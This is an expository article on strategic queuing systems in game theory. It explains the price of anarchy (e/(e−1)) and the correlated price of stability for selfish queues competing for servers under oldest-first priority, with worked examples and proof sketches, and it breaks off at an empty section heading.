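# Price of anarchy and correlated price of stability for selfish agents sharing servers, and what they imply for learning

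## Queues, servers and the two efficiency ratios

In a strategic queuing system, a model from algorithmic game theory, several selfish agents each have a queue of jobs and compete for a shared set of servers. The usual example is a computer network, where the agents are routers, the jobs are packets of data, and a router must resend any packet that isn't served. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) introduced the version that most later work builds on. It extended an earlier model, in which a single queue learns which server is best, to many selfish queues.

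Most theory of repeated games assumes that every round starts afresh. This is reasonable for some situations, such as Gaitonde and Tardos's example of rush-hour traffic, where Monday's jam is gone by Tuesday morning. In this model, though, a packet that fails is resent and competes again in the next step, so a bad round makes the following one harder, and a system with too much conflict over its servers can fall behind permanently.

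How much spare capacity prevents this depends on how the agents behave. If each agent settles on its own random rule for choosing servers, and none could do better by changing its rule alone, the servers may need to be up to e/(e−1), or about 1.58, times as fast as they would under a central scheduler. If the agents can follow a shared random schedule that none of them wants to leave, they need no extra capacity, a ratio of 1. *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems* (Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet, 2021) interprets 1.58 as the *price of anarchy* and 1 as the *correlated price of stability*.

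### One step of the system

There are n queues and m servers, and time moves in discrete steps. Queue i has an arrival rate λᵢ and server j has a service rate μⱼ, both probabilities. The rates are fixed, and the queues are not given them.

1. Each queue i receives a new packet with probability λᵢ, independently of everything else. The packet carries a timestamp with its time of arrival.
2. Every queue that holds a packet picks one server and sends its oldest packet there.
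3. Each server takes the oldest packet that reached it and ignores the rest. It processes that packet successfully with probability μⱼ.
4. All other packets go back to their queues, as does the chosen packet if the attempt failed. Each queue observes only whether its own packet cleared.

The last point matters for learning because a queue whose packet comes back cannot tell whether the server chose an older packet or failed to process its own, and it learns nothing about the servers it did not try. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine she played.

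Servers have no buffer, meaning no place to keep a packet between steps, so a queue can use only one server at a time. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a queue that receives a packet every second step on average (λ = 1/2) and servers that each succeed one time in three. However many of these servers there are, they cannot keep up with the queue.

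The other choice is the oldest-first rule. Gaitonde and Tardos also considered servers that pick at random among the packets they receive, and found that selfish queues with little traffic can then crowd the fast servers and leave the busy queues without enough service. For large n, they construct systems in which every queue always sends to the server where its chance of success is highest, and the backlog grows without bound, even though a central scheduler could keep up with all arrival rates multiplied by a factor of order n^(1/3). Oldest-first priority fixes this because a queue that falls behind holds older packets and so wins more of its conflicts. Queues with younger packets then lose at the good servers and have a reason to go elsewhere.

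### Stable and strongly stable

Let Q be the number of packets waiting at a queue at time t. A system is *stable* if Q/t tends to 0 with probability 1 for every queue, so no backlog grows in proportion to time. It is *strongly stable* if, for every power r, the expected value of Qʳ stays below a constant that does not depend on t. Strong stability implies stability, but the converse fails even with one queue and one server.

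With λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.5, the backlog rises by one when a packet arrives and the server fails, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It falls by one when no packet arrives and the server succeeds, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The backlog therefore drifts towards zero whenever it is positive, and the system is strongly stable. The same holds whenever λ is below μ.

Now let λ = μ = 0.5. At each step the backlog rises by one with probability 0.25 and falls by one with probability 0.25, so it is a random walk with no drift and a floor at zero. Its expected size grows like √t and roughly doubles when the number of steps quadruples. No constant bounds it, so the system is not strongly stable, but it is stable because √t/t goes to zero.

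With λ = 0.6 and μ = 0.45, the queue gains 0.15 packets per step on average. After a thousand steps about 150 packets are waiting, and the system is unstable under either definition of stability.

A second paper by Gaitonde and Tardos, *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), tracks the age of a queue's oldest packet instead of the number of packets. In an overloaded queue, the oldest packet gets one step older each step. With probability μ it clears, and the packet behind it arrived 1/λ steps later on average. So the age grows at a rate of 1 − μ/λ, which is 0.25 in the example. After a thousand steps the oldest packet is about 250 steps old, and since 0.6 packets arrived per step on average, about 150 are waiting, as before. Age and backlog lead to the same conclusion about stability, but age is easier to work with because the oldest-first rule uses it.

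### Slack

With several queues, a comparison of total service with total arrivals is not enough, as the queue facing many slow servers has already shown. The right comparison goes down the ranks. Number the queues from the highest arrival rate to the lowest and the servers from the fastest to the slowest, adding servers of rate 0 if there are fewer servers than queues. The *slack* η is the largest number for which

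μ₁ + … + μₖ ≥ η (λ₁ + … + λₖ) for every k from 1 to n.

The slack is the smallest ratio, over all k, of the total rate of the k fastest servers to the total arrival rate of the k busiest queues. Every k matters because the k busiest queues send at most k packets in a step, so they can use at most k servers. For example, two queues with arrival rates 0.6 and 0.2 and two servers with rates 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 for k = 1 and 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 for k = 2. The slack is therefore 1.17, so all arrival rates could rise by about 17 percent before the busiest queue used up the fastest server. With λ = 1/2 and servers of rate 1/3, the slack is 2/3 however many servers there are.

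Leaving aside degenerate cases with rates equal to 1, a central scheduler who knows all the rates and tells every queue where to send can keep the system strongly stable if and only if the slack is above 1. The proof is in the discussion of central coordination below. For any kind of behavior by the queues, the *capacity factor* is the smallest number c such that slack above c guarantees stability whenever the queues behave that way. Central scheduling has a capacity factor of 1, which serves as the baseline for other kinds of behavior.

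### Three kinds of equilibrium

Selfish queues have no scheduler, so predicting what they will do requires a notion of equilibrium. A single step with two queues and two servers is enough to introduce the three notions relevant here. Each queue holds one packet, and both packets are equally old. If both queues choose the same server, a coin flip decides which packet it tries to serve. The fast server succeeds with probability 0.75 and the slow one with 0.6. Each entry below gives the probability that the first queue's packet clears, then the second's.

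| | Second queue: fast | Second queue: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **First queue: fast** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75, 0.6 |
| **First queue: slow** | 0.6, 0.75 | 0.3, 0.3 |

In a *Nash equilibrium* the agents choose independently, possibly at random, and none can gain by changing its own choice alone. Sending one queue to each server is a Nash equilibrium because the queue at the slow server clears 0.6 packets per step on average and would clear only 0.375 if it moved. There are two such equilibria, and the queues cannot settle which of them takes the slow server without some way to communicate. The third Nash equilibrium is symmetric. Each queue picks the fast server with probability 2/3, and since either server then gives it 0.5 packets per step on average, it gains nothing by changing its odds. The queues choose the same server five times in nine, and together they clear an average of 1.0 packets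 per step, compared with 1.35 when they split.

Robert Aumann introduced the *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. A trusted mediator draws a joint plan from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each agent its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having heard its instruction, gains by disobeying. Here the mediator can flip a fair coin to decide which queue goes to the fast server. A queue told "fast" knows that the other is at the slow server, so it gets 0.75 by obeying and 0.3 by switching. A queue told "slow" gets 0.6 by obeying and 0.375 by switching. Both therefore obey and never collide, and each clears with probability 0.675, compared with 0.5 when they randomize independently. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) give the traffic light as a familiar example. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium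 in which the instructions are independent.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium*, introduced by Moulin and Vial in 1978, is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, explains that the difference is one of timing. The agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the instruction, and its only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. With only two actions, the two conditions are equivalent, because committing to the fast server changes play only when the instruction would have been "slow". To see a difference, suppose the queues can also hold a packet back for a payoff of 0. The mediator tells both queues to hold one time in ten, and flips the coin as before the other nine times.

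A queue that follows this plan clears with probability 0.9 × 0.675 ≈ 0.61. If it always sends to the fast server, it clears with probability 0.9 × 0.5625 + 0.1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.58. Always sending to the slow server or always holding does worse, so following the plan is best and the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a queue told to hold knows that both servers are free and would do better to send.

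### Regret

The queues in the model do not know the service rates, so they cannot compute an equilibrium. They have to learn from which packets clear, and regret is the standard measure of how well they do it. For each server, we count the steps in a window of time at which the queue's packet would have cleared if the queue had sent it there in that step. The queue's regret is the highest of these counts minus the number of packets it cleared. If a queue cleared 430 packets in 1,000 steps, and the best single server would have cleared 450, its regret is 20, or 0.02 per step. A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret per step goes to zero as the window grows. Many off-the-shelf algorithms achieve this, even against opponents who adapt.

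When every player of an ordinary repeated game is a no-regret learner, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This result assumes that rounds are independent, which they are not in a queueing system.

This definition of regret is also narrower than it may sound. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, describe it as a one-step counterfactual, which changes the queue's choice in one step and leaves the history and all later steps as they were. If the queue had used another server throughout, its packets would have had different ages, it would have won and lost different conflicts, and its rivals might have moved to other servers. *Policy regret* includes these effects. It is the difference between what the queue cleared and what it would have cleared had it played the alternative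 the whole time. Ordinary regret suits an agent that judges each step by itself, while policy regret suits a patient one.

### From ratios of cost to ratios of capacity

The price of anarchy goes back to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's *Worst-case Equilibria*, which first appeared as a conference paper in 1999. It is usually defined as the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest cost that central control could achieve. The *price of stability* uses the best Nash equilibrium instead.

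An example in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* shows how far apart the price of anarchy and the price of stability can be. Suppose k players want to connect the same two points, and they can split the cost of either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving. The price of anarchy is therefore k. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal, so the price of stability is 1. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the best equilibrium is the fair benchmark when a protocol proposes a solution and users only have to accept it.

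Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, extended these ratios to correlated equilibria, taking the worst for the correlated price of anarchy and the best for the *correlated price of stability*. They point out that the optimistic version makes much more sense once there is a mediator, because the mediator can pick which equilibrium to recommend. For congestion games in which the cost of a facility rises linearly with its users, they put the correlated price of anarchy of the average cost at 2.5 and the price of stability between 1.577 and 1.6. (That 1.577 is 1 + √3/3. Its closeness to e/(e−1) is a coincidence.)

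Performance in the two-server example is the number of packets cleared, so the optimum is the numerator in both ratios. The worst Nash equilibrium clears 1.0 packets and the optimum clears 1.35, so the price of anarchy is 1.35. The coin-flipping mediator reaches the optimum, so the correlated price of stability is 1.

This works for one step. Now suppose the same two queues face the same two servers forever, each queue receives packets at rate λ, and each keeps choosing the fast server with probability 2/3. The natural cost is now the backlog. At λ = 0.55, an average of 1.1 packets arrive per step and the queues clear 1.0, so the backlog grows by 0.1 packets per step. A central scheduler could clear 1.35 and would keep the backlog bounded, so the ratio of the two backlogs goes to infinity. At λ = 0.65 the backlog grows three times as fast, but the ratio still goes to infinity, so it does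 not distinguish a small shortfall from a large one.

These queues keep up as long as λ is below 0.5. At λ = 0.5 the slack is 1.35, so queues that behave this way need slack above 1.35 on these two servers. This is the same number as in the one-step game, but here it measures capacity.

This approach has a precedent in research on road and network traffic, which Roughgarden (2020) surveys in *Resource Augmentation*. There too the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large, even with two parallel roads. But Roughgarden and Tardos showed in 2002 that the total delay of selfish traffic is no more than that of optimally routed traffic of twice the volume. If each link's delay becomes infinite as its load reaches capacity, this means that selfish routing on links with doubled capacity does at least as well as the best routing on the original links. In practice, Roughgarden suggests working out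 what an ideal controller would need and then scaling it up by the factor in the theorem.

Gaitonde and Tardos extend the idea to queues, in what they call "a slight abuse" of the term. In their *patient queuing game*, each queue chooses one probability distribution over servers and keeps it forever, and its cost is the long-run rate at which its oldest packet ages. To define the price of anarchy, they take a system that a central scheduler could keep stable and divide every arrival rate by α. The price of anarchy is the largest α, over all such systems, at which some Nash equilibrium can still leave a queue's oldest packet aging at a positive rate. Dividing the arrival rates by α multiplies the slack by α, so this is the capacity factor for Nash equilibria. The correlated price of stability is the slack above which at least one correlated equilibrium is stable.

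Capacity factors do not measure how long the queues are once they stop growing, which would matter to an engineer. A queue with λ only just below μ is strongly stable, but its backlog can still be very long.

The table gives the capacity factors that the following sections derive. *The Price of Anarchy of Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2023) proves that the values for Nash equilibria and for no-regret learners are both tight, meaning that no smaller factor suffices in general.

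| How the queues behave | Capacity factor | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the best correlated equilibrium | 1 | Correlated price of stability |
| They play any Nash equilibrium of the patient queuing game | e/(e−1) ≈ 1.58 | Price of anarchy |
| They are no-regret learners, each judging one step at a time | 2 | None in common use |

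## The worst Nash equilibrium of patient queues

In the patient queuing game, the queues choose once and live with the result. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that queue i sends to server j. Whenever queue i holds a packet, it draws a server from its distribution, independently of the other queues and of everything that happened before. Its cost is

cᵢ = lim Tᵢ(t)/t as t → ∞,

where Tᵢ(t) is the age of its oldest packet at time t, or 0 if it has none.

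The price of anarchy is the slack up to which some Nash equilibrium can still give a queue a positive cost. One growing queue in one equilibrium is therefore enough to count against a system, even if its other equilibria are good.

Calculating this number requires a formula for the cost, and it isn't obvious that one exists. The limit might not exist, or it might differ between runs of the system, depending on which queue had bad luck early on.

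### How fast each queue falls behind

The aging rate of a single overloaded queue, 1 − μ/λ, has a counterpart for a set S of queues, as long as all of them hold packets and win every conflict with queues outside S. A server is then idle, as far as S is concerned, only when no member of S sends to it. So S clears on average

C(S) = Σⱼ μⱼ (1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ))

packets per step, where the sum runs over the servers and the product over the queues in S. Let λ(S) be the total arrival rate of those queues and call f(S) = C(S)/λ(S) the *service ratio* of S. If f(S) is below 1, the set cannot keep up, and on average its oldest packets age by 1 − f(S) per step.

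Gaitonde and Tardos turn this into a rule that gives the cost of every queue:

1. Find the set S with the smallest service ratio. If several sets tie, take the largest.
2. If the ratio is at least 1, every remaining queue has cost 0, and the calculation ends. Otherwise every queue in S has cost 1 − f(S).
3. Remove the queues in S. Because their packets will be older than everyone else's, they win all their conflicts, and the others can use a server only when no queue in S sends to it. Multiply each service rate μⱼ by the probability of that, and return to step 1 with the queues that are left.

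For example, take two queues with arrival rates 0.8 and 0.35 and two servers with rates 0.9 and 0.4. The slack is 1.125, so a central scheduler could keep up with arrivals. Suppose each queue flips a fair coin in every step to choose its server. With priority, the busy queue would clear 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 packets per step, a service ratio of 0.81. The other queue would also clear 0.65 with priority, a ratio of 1.86. Together, they would use each server three-quarters of the time and clear 0.975, a ratio of 0.85. The busy queue has the smallest ratio, so it forms the first group, and its cost is 0.19. It leaves each server free half the time, which cuts the service rates for the other queue to 0.45 and 0.2. That queue now clears 0.325 packets per step against arrivals of 0.35, so its ratio is 0.93 and its cost is 0.07. After a thousand steps, the oldest packets in the two queues are about 188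 and 71 steps old.

Fu, Hu and Lin (2022), in *Stability of Decentralized Queueing Networks Beyond Complete Bipartite Cases*, compare the first step to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The fastest-growing group consists of the queues that would fall behind fastest even if they had priority over all the others. No other group can overtake it, because a group that became older would get priority and then clear a larger share of its arrivals than the fastest-growing group does.

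### Why luck does not matter in the long run

Gaitonde and Tardos prove that, with probability 1, Tᵢ(t)/t converges to the cost that the rule gives. The proof for the first group, S₁, combines an upper bound on the age of the oldest queue with a lower bound on the average age.

For the upper bound, consider the queues whose packets are oldest at some moment. They have priority over all the others, and their service ratio is at least f(S₁), since that is the smallest ratio of any set. So as a group they age by at most 1 − f(S₁) per step on average. But priorities within the group change from step to step, and one member might age faster than the rest. To rule this out, Gaitonde and Tardos cut a long window of time into blocks and use induction on the number of old queues. If the ages are close together after a block, the group has cleared enough packets to bring all the ages down. If there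 is a gap between the ages, the queues above it are a smaller group with priority over the rest, and the induction hypothesis covers them. The chance that the greatest age grows noticeably faster than 1 − f(S₁) per step then shrinks exponentially with the length of the window.

The lower bound uses the sum of λᵢTᵢ over the queues in S₁. Each step adds λ(S₁) to this sum, because every packet gets one step older. When queue i clears a packet, Tᵢ falls by the gap between arrivals, which averages 1/λᵢ, so the sum falls by 1 on average for every queue i. The group clears at most C(S₁) packets per step on average. Dividing the sum by λ(S₁) gives the group's weighted average age, which therefore grows by at least 1 − f(S₁) per step on average.

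Since the oldest queue ages no faster than this rate and the average ages no slower, every queue in S₁ ages at exactly this rate. Either bound can fail by chance in a particular window, but if the windows keep getting longer, the failure probabilities have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the bounds then fail in only finitely many windows, which do not affect the limit. After that, the age gap between S₁ and the other queues grows in proportion to time, so S₁ wins every conflict with them. The same argument then applies to the next group with the reduced service rates.

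### A queue that gains by using the worse server

Gaitonde and Tardos use a small example to show the effect of patience. Two queues each have arrival rate 0.51, and the servers have rates 1 and 0.49. If both queues always send to the fast server, it clears one packet per step while 1.02 arrive. The pair's service ratio is 1/1.02, and both queues age by about 0.02 per step.

Suppose queue 1 sends a share p of its packets to the slow server while queue 2 stays where it is. Together they clear 1 + 0.49p packets per step, which exceeds their combined arrival rate of 1.02 when p is above 0.02/0.49 ≈ 0.04. Queue 1 alone with priority clears (1 − p) + 0.49p = 1 − 0.51p, which exceeds its arrival rate of 0.51 when p is below 0.49/0.51 ≈ 0.96. For p between these values, every service ratio is above 1 and the system is stable.

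| Share p that queue 1 sends to the slow server | Cost of queue 1 | Cost of queue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0 |

So both queues choosing the fast server is not an equilibrium of the patient game. Yet a queue that considers only the current step has no reason to move, since it clears half a packet per step at the fast server and would clear 0.49 at the slow one. The gain from moving comes later. While queue 1 is at the slow server, queue 2 has the fast server to itself and clears its old packets. Queue 2's remaining packets are younger, so queue 1 wins more often when it returns to the fast server.

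In a group that ages together, what counts for a patient queue is the total that the group clears. When two members send to the same server, it can process only one packet, and the member that wins the conflict gets a younger packet and loses priority in later ones. Queue i therefore adds to the group's total at server j only when no other member is there. Per unit of probability, it adds

vᵢⱼ = μⱼ Πᵣ (1 − pᵣⱼ),

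where the product runs over the other members r of the group. In the example, the fast server has v = 0 for queue 1, because queue 2 is always there, while the slow server has v = 0.49.

The one-step game with service rates 0.75 and 0.6, whose symmetric equilibrium puts probability 2/3 on the fast server, shows the same difference. Suppose the queues receive more packets than they can clear. At the one-step equilibrium, v is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 for the fast server and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 for the slow one, so a patient queue would shift towards the slow server. The two values are equal when both queues choose the fast server with probability 5/9, and then neither queue can do better by changing its strategy. The pair clears 1.017 packets per step, slightly more than the 1.0 of the one-step equilibrium. The optimum is 1.35, which is 1.33 times what the patient queues clear.

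### Overlapping bottlenecks and the existence of equilibria

The total C(S) is *submodular*, meaning that it has diminishing returns. A queue that joins S adds packets only at servers that S has left free, and there are fewer of those as S grows. Much of the theory follows from this property and the fact that arrival rates add up.

Call a set *tight* if its service ratio equals the smallest ratio, θ. Suppose that S and T are tight and overlap. Diminishing returns give

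C(S ∪ T) + C(S ∩ T) ≤ C(S) + C(T) = θλ(S) + θλ(T) = θλ(S ∪ T) + θλ(S ∩ T).

Since θ is the smallest ratio, C(S ∪ T) is at least θλ(S ∪ T) and C(S ∩ T) is at least θλ(S ∩ T). Both must be equalities, so the union and the intersection are tight. Two tight sets that don't overlap also have a tight union, and their queues never use the same server. There is therefore one largest tight set, which we can use to break ties in step 1. The structure also lets us find this set in polynomial time, without checking all 2ⁿ − 1 candidates.

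Costs depend continuously on the probabilities. A tiny change in one queue's distribution can change which set has the smallest ratio, but only if the old and new sets have nearly equal ratios, so no queue's cost jumps.

Gaitonde and Tardos then show that when one queue moves gradually from one distribution to another, its cost may fall, stay level and rise, as in the table above, but never falls again once it has started to rise. So if two distributions are both best for the queue, every mixture of them is too. The set of best replies is therefore convex, and the other conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem follow from continuity. The theorem then guarantees a Nash equilibrium, a choice of distributions in which each queue's distribution is a best reply to the others.

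### Uniform mixing as the worst case

Take n queues with the same arrival rate λ and n perfect servers, which succeed every time. A fixed assignment, with one server for each queue, would clear all packets for any λ below 1. Suppose instead that every queue chooses uniformly among the n servers. This is the classic problem of throwing n balls into n bins, where on average more than a third of the bins stay empty if n is large. A server receives no packet with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, so the queues clear

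1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

packets each per step, and they fall behind if λ is larger than that.

No queue can lower its cost by deviating from the uniform distribution. Every server has the same value v = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ for it, so the total that all n queues clear stays the same wherever it sends its packets. The deviating queue also always remains in the set with the smallest service ratio, because any set without it is smaller and suffers fewer collisions per member.

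The slack of this system is 1/λ, so the equilibrium is unstable whenever the slack is below 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ).

| Number of queues and servers | Packets cleared per queue and step | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.58 |
| n → ∞ | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | e/(e−1) ≈ 1.58 |

With ten queues and λ = 0.7, for example, each queue receives 0.7 packets per step and clears 0.651, so after a thousand steps about 49 packets are waiting in each. Under a fixed assignment, every server would be idle 30 percent of the time.

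The fixed assignment is also a Nash equilibrium of this game, and a much better one, but uniform mixing shows that the price of anarchy is at least e/(e−1). The rest of the argument must show that no equilibrium of any system is worse.

### Why switching servers gives only a factor of 2

Suppose that some equilibrium is unstable, so that the first group S₁, with k queues, has a service ratio below 1. Assume for now that S₁ is the only tight set. If queue i in S₁ moves a little probability from server j to server j′, the group's total C(S₁) changes in proportion to vᵢⱼ′ − vᵢⱼ. In equilibrium this difference cannot be positive, so every server that queue i uses has at least as high a value for it as any server it doesn't use.

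A short argument from this condition gives a factor of 2. Gaitonde and Tardos mention it in a sentence, and Fu and colleagues write out a proof for a more general model. Suppose each of the k queues is assigned to a different one of the k fastest servers. Let M be the total rate of those servers, and let E be the part of M that the group leaves unused, which is the sum over those servers of the server's rate times the probability that no member of S₁ sends there. The group clears at least M − E.

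Let s be the server assigned to queue i. The value of s for queue i is at least the unused part of s's rate, because s is free of other members at least as often as it is free of everyone. By the equilibrium condition, the servers that queue i actually uses are worth at least as much, so queue i adds at least that unused part to the group's total. Summed over all k queues, these additions are at least E. They are also at most C(S₁), because they count only the packets that go to a server with exactly one member present. So C(S₁) is at least both M − E and E, and hence at least M/2.

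With slack η, M is at least η times the total arrival rate of the k busiest queues, and so at least ηλ(S₁). The service ratio of S₁ is then at least η/2. If η > 2, this contradicts the assumption that the ratio was below 1, so every equilibrium is stable.

The factor of 2 is the same as for no-regret learners, but it is a separate result. Fu and colleagues point out that queues that keep playing a patient equilibrium may have regret, so the theorems about no-regret learners do not apply to them. Queue 1 in the 0.51 example has regret because it keeps using a server that looks worse at every step.

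### Spreading the load gives 1.58

The argument above would be tight only if the group could leave half of the rate of its k servers unused without any collisions. But k queues that always send somewhere put a total probability of k on the servers. Call the sum of the group's probabilities at a server its *load*. If each of the k fastest servers has load 1, then by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the probability that none of the k queues sends to a given server is largest when each sends with probability 1/k. This maximum is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is less than 1/e ≈ 0.37, so the group would clear at least 63 percent of M.

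In an actual equilibrium the load may be uneven, since queues may crowd the fast servers and leave slower ones nearly empty. Gaitonde and Tardos therefore deform the equilibrium by continuously moving probability from servers with load above 1 to those among the k fastest with load below 1, until each of the k fastest has load exactly 1. They show that the group's total never rises as they do so.

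The first small move cannot raise the total, because of the equilibrium condition. Later moves start from distributions that are no longer an equilibrium, but they don't bring a gain either. Overloaded servers only lose probability, so those still above the target are freer than in equilibrium and worth at least as much to each queue that remains there. Underloaded servers only gain probability, so they are worth no more than before. A move that brought no gain at the start therefore still brings none.

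At the end, the load is even and the group clears at least (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ)M. The equilibrium cleared at least as much, so its service ratio is at least

η (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) > η (1 − 1/e).

If the slack η is e/(e−1) or more, this is above 1, which again contradicts the assumption that the group was falling behind. In a system with n queues, k is at most n, so by the first expression, slack above 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ) is enough. Uniform mixing requires exactly this value, so the table of slacks gives the true capacity factor for each n. For example, slack above 4/3 is enough for two patient queues.

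The target load need not be 1 on each of the k fastest servers. Gaitonde and Tardos state their main theorem for any loads x₁, …, xₘ that add up to k:

f(S₁) ≥ min {1, minₖ maxₓ Σⱼ μⱼ (1 − (1 − xⱼ/k)ᵏ) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ)}.

This can prove stability for systems whose slack is below e/(e−1), about 1.58. The 0.51 example has a slack of 1.46. For k = 1, the fraction is 1/0.51 = 1.96. For k = 2, a load of 1 on each server gives 0.75 × 1.49/1.02 = 1.10. Both exceed 1, so every Nash equilibrium of that system is stable.

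### Several bottlenecks at once

The proof so far has assumed a single tight set. When there are several, a queue may belong to more than one, and its cost depends on whichever is worst off. Different moves may then fail because they harm different tight sets, so the condition that every server a queue uses is worth at least as much to the whole group no longer holds.

Gaitonde and Tardos illustrate this with four queues and three perfect servers in a row. The two outer queues each have arrival rate 0.52. One always sends to the left server and the other to the right server. The two inner queues each have arrival rate 0.91 and split their packets evenly between the middle server and the outer server on their own side.

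The inner pair of queues, with priority, clears 1.75 packets per step (0.5 at each outer server and 0.75 in the middle) and receives 1.82. All four queues together clear 2.75 and receive 2.86. The ratio of packets cleared to packets received is 0.96 in both cases, and also for the inner pair plus either outer queue, so all of these sets are tight. Every queue ages by about 0.04 per step, even though the slack is 1.05 and a central scheduler could keep up.

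The inner queue on the left cannot gain by deviating. If it shifts towards the middle server, where the other inner queue already spends half its time, the inner pair clears less. If it shifts towards the left server, the four queues together clear less, because the outer queue is always there. Either way, it ends up in a set that ages faster. The other queues cannot gain by deviating either, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium.

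The deformation has to fit this structure. The server loads are 1.5, 1 and 1.5, and an even spread would put 4/3 on each server. If the inner queues moved 1/6 of their probability from the outer servers to the middle one, the loads would be even, but the total for all four queues would rise, so the result would be useless as a lower bound. If the outer queues make the same move instead, the total falls from 2.75 to 2.66. Giving all four queues the same distribution lowers it to 2.41, which the theorem compares with 2.86.

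To find the right order in general, Gaitonde and Tardos sort the queues of S₁ into levels. The smallest tight sets form level 1. Once these are given priority and removed, the smallest tight sets among the remaining queues form level 2, and so on. In the example, the inner pair is level 1, and each outer queue is a level 2 set by itself. Gaitonde and Tardos prove that if a queue at some level makes a move that fails to help one of its tight sets, the move also fails to help a tight set that contains every queue at that level or below. So one family of nested sets is enough to explain why a queue stays where it is.

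The deformation starts with the top level. For these queues, the only tight set that contains all levels up to their own is S₁, so their moves cannot raise the total for S₁. Once they have left the overloaded servers, only queues from lower levels remain there. When the next level moves, an overloaded server therefore has the same value to S₁ as to the smaller tight set that kept the queue from deviating at the equilibrium. An underloaded server has only gained probability, so it is worth no more than before. Hence the equilibrium condition for the smaller set also holds for S₁, and the argument continues down to level 1.

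### Why the usual method falls short

Most proofs about the price of anarchy fit a method that Roughgarden calls smoothness. At equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone to its part in the optimal solution. This gives an inequality for each player, and combining the inequalities gives a bound on the equilibrium. The factor-of-2 argument works this way, with the k fastest servers standing in for the optimum.

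A complete switch gives little information about this game, because a queue's cost isn't proportional to the probability it moves. In the 0.51 example, a complete switch to the slow server would double queue 1's cost, while a switch of 5 percent would reduce it to zero. For the same reason, the usual principle that a player who mixes between two actions must find them equally good fails here, at least when the actions are judged by immediate payoff. Gaitonde and Tardos therefore have to make small changes and follow them from start to finish. The closest precedent they name is an argument by Johari and Tsitsiklis about sharing network capacity, which gradually simplifies the problem and keeps the solution an equilibrium at each stage. Gaitonde and Tardos's deformation passes through distributions that are not equilibria, so they need a separate argument that moves remain harmful.

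### Conditions on the result

The bound of 1.58 depends on the oldest-first rule. If servers pick at random, selfish queues can be unstable even with a large slack, and Gaitonde and Tardos note that patience does not help then. The rule matters because the proof relies throughout on a group gaining priority when it falls behind.

It also matters that every queue can reach every server. Fu and colleagues prove that doubling the capacity is enough to make every Nash equilibrium stable when some queues can reach only some servers, but they do not know whether a smaller factor would do. The rule for growth rates carries over to this setting, but the deformation is harder to carry over because a queue that should move probability to an underloaded server may have no connection to it.

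A more basic restriction is that each queue commits to one distribution forever. It cannot, for instance, use the fast server when its packets are old and leave it to others otherwise. Gaitonde and Tardos leave open whether a similar result holds for a larger class of strategies, whose equilibria could be better or worse than the ones in the theorem. They also don't say how the queues would find an equilibrium, and they leave open whether a natural form of learning could lead to one. The costs depend on all the arrival and service rates and on the other queues' distributions, none of which a queue observes. More recent work by Palma Foster and Tardos, on servers with room for one packet, returns to queues that judge each step by itself.

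Finally, the cost measures only linear growth over time. In the 0.51 example, queue 1 has cost 0 for every p from about 0.04 to 0.96, so it has no reason to prefer any of these values. The resulting Nash equilibria can have very different backlogs. With p = 0.5, the pair can clear 1.245 packets per step, and backlogs stay short. With p = 0.042, it can clear only 1.0206 against arrivals of 1.02, and the typical backlog runs to hundreds of packets. In the equilibrium exactly at the lower threshold, capacity equals arrivals, so the system is stable but not strongly stable.

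Gaitonde and Tardos prove that a group with a service ratio strictly above 1 is strongly stable, but the theorem about equilibria guarantees only a ratio of at least 1. They suggest defining the game by the service ratios, without treating all values above 1 as equally good. For queues that start equally far behind, a ratio above 1 measures how quickly they catch up, so under this definition patient queues would have a reason to aim for a ratio above 1.

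## Central coordination as a correlated equilibrium

Patient queues may need up to 1.58 times the capacity of a centrally scheduled system because each randomizes on its own and they collide. A scheduler who tells every queue where to send avoids these collisions. Central scheduling can keep a system strongly stable exactly when the slack is above 1, meaning that for every k, the total service rate of the k fastest servers exceeds the total arrival rate of the k busiest queues. Gaitonde and Tardos prove this by constructing the schedule explicitly, and selfish queues have no reason to deviate from it.

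### Too little capacity

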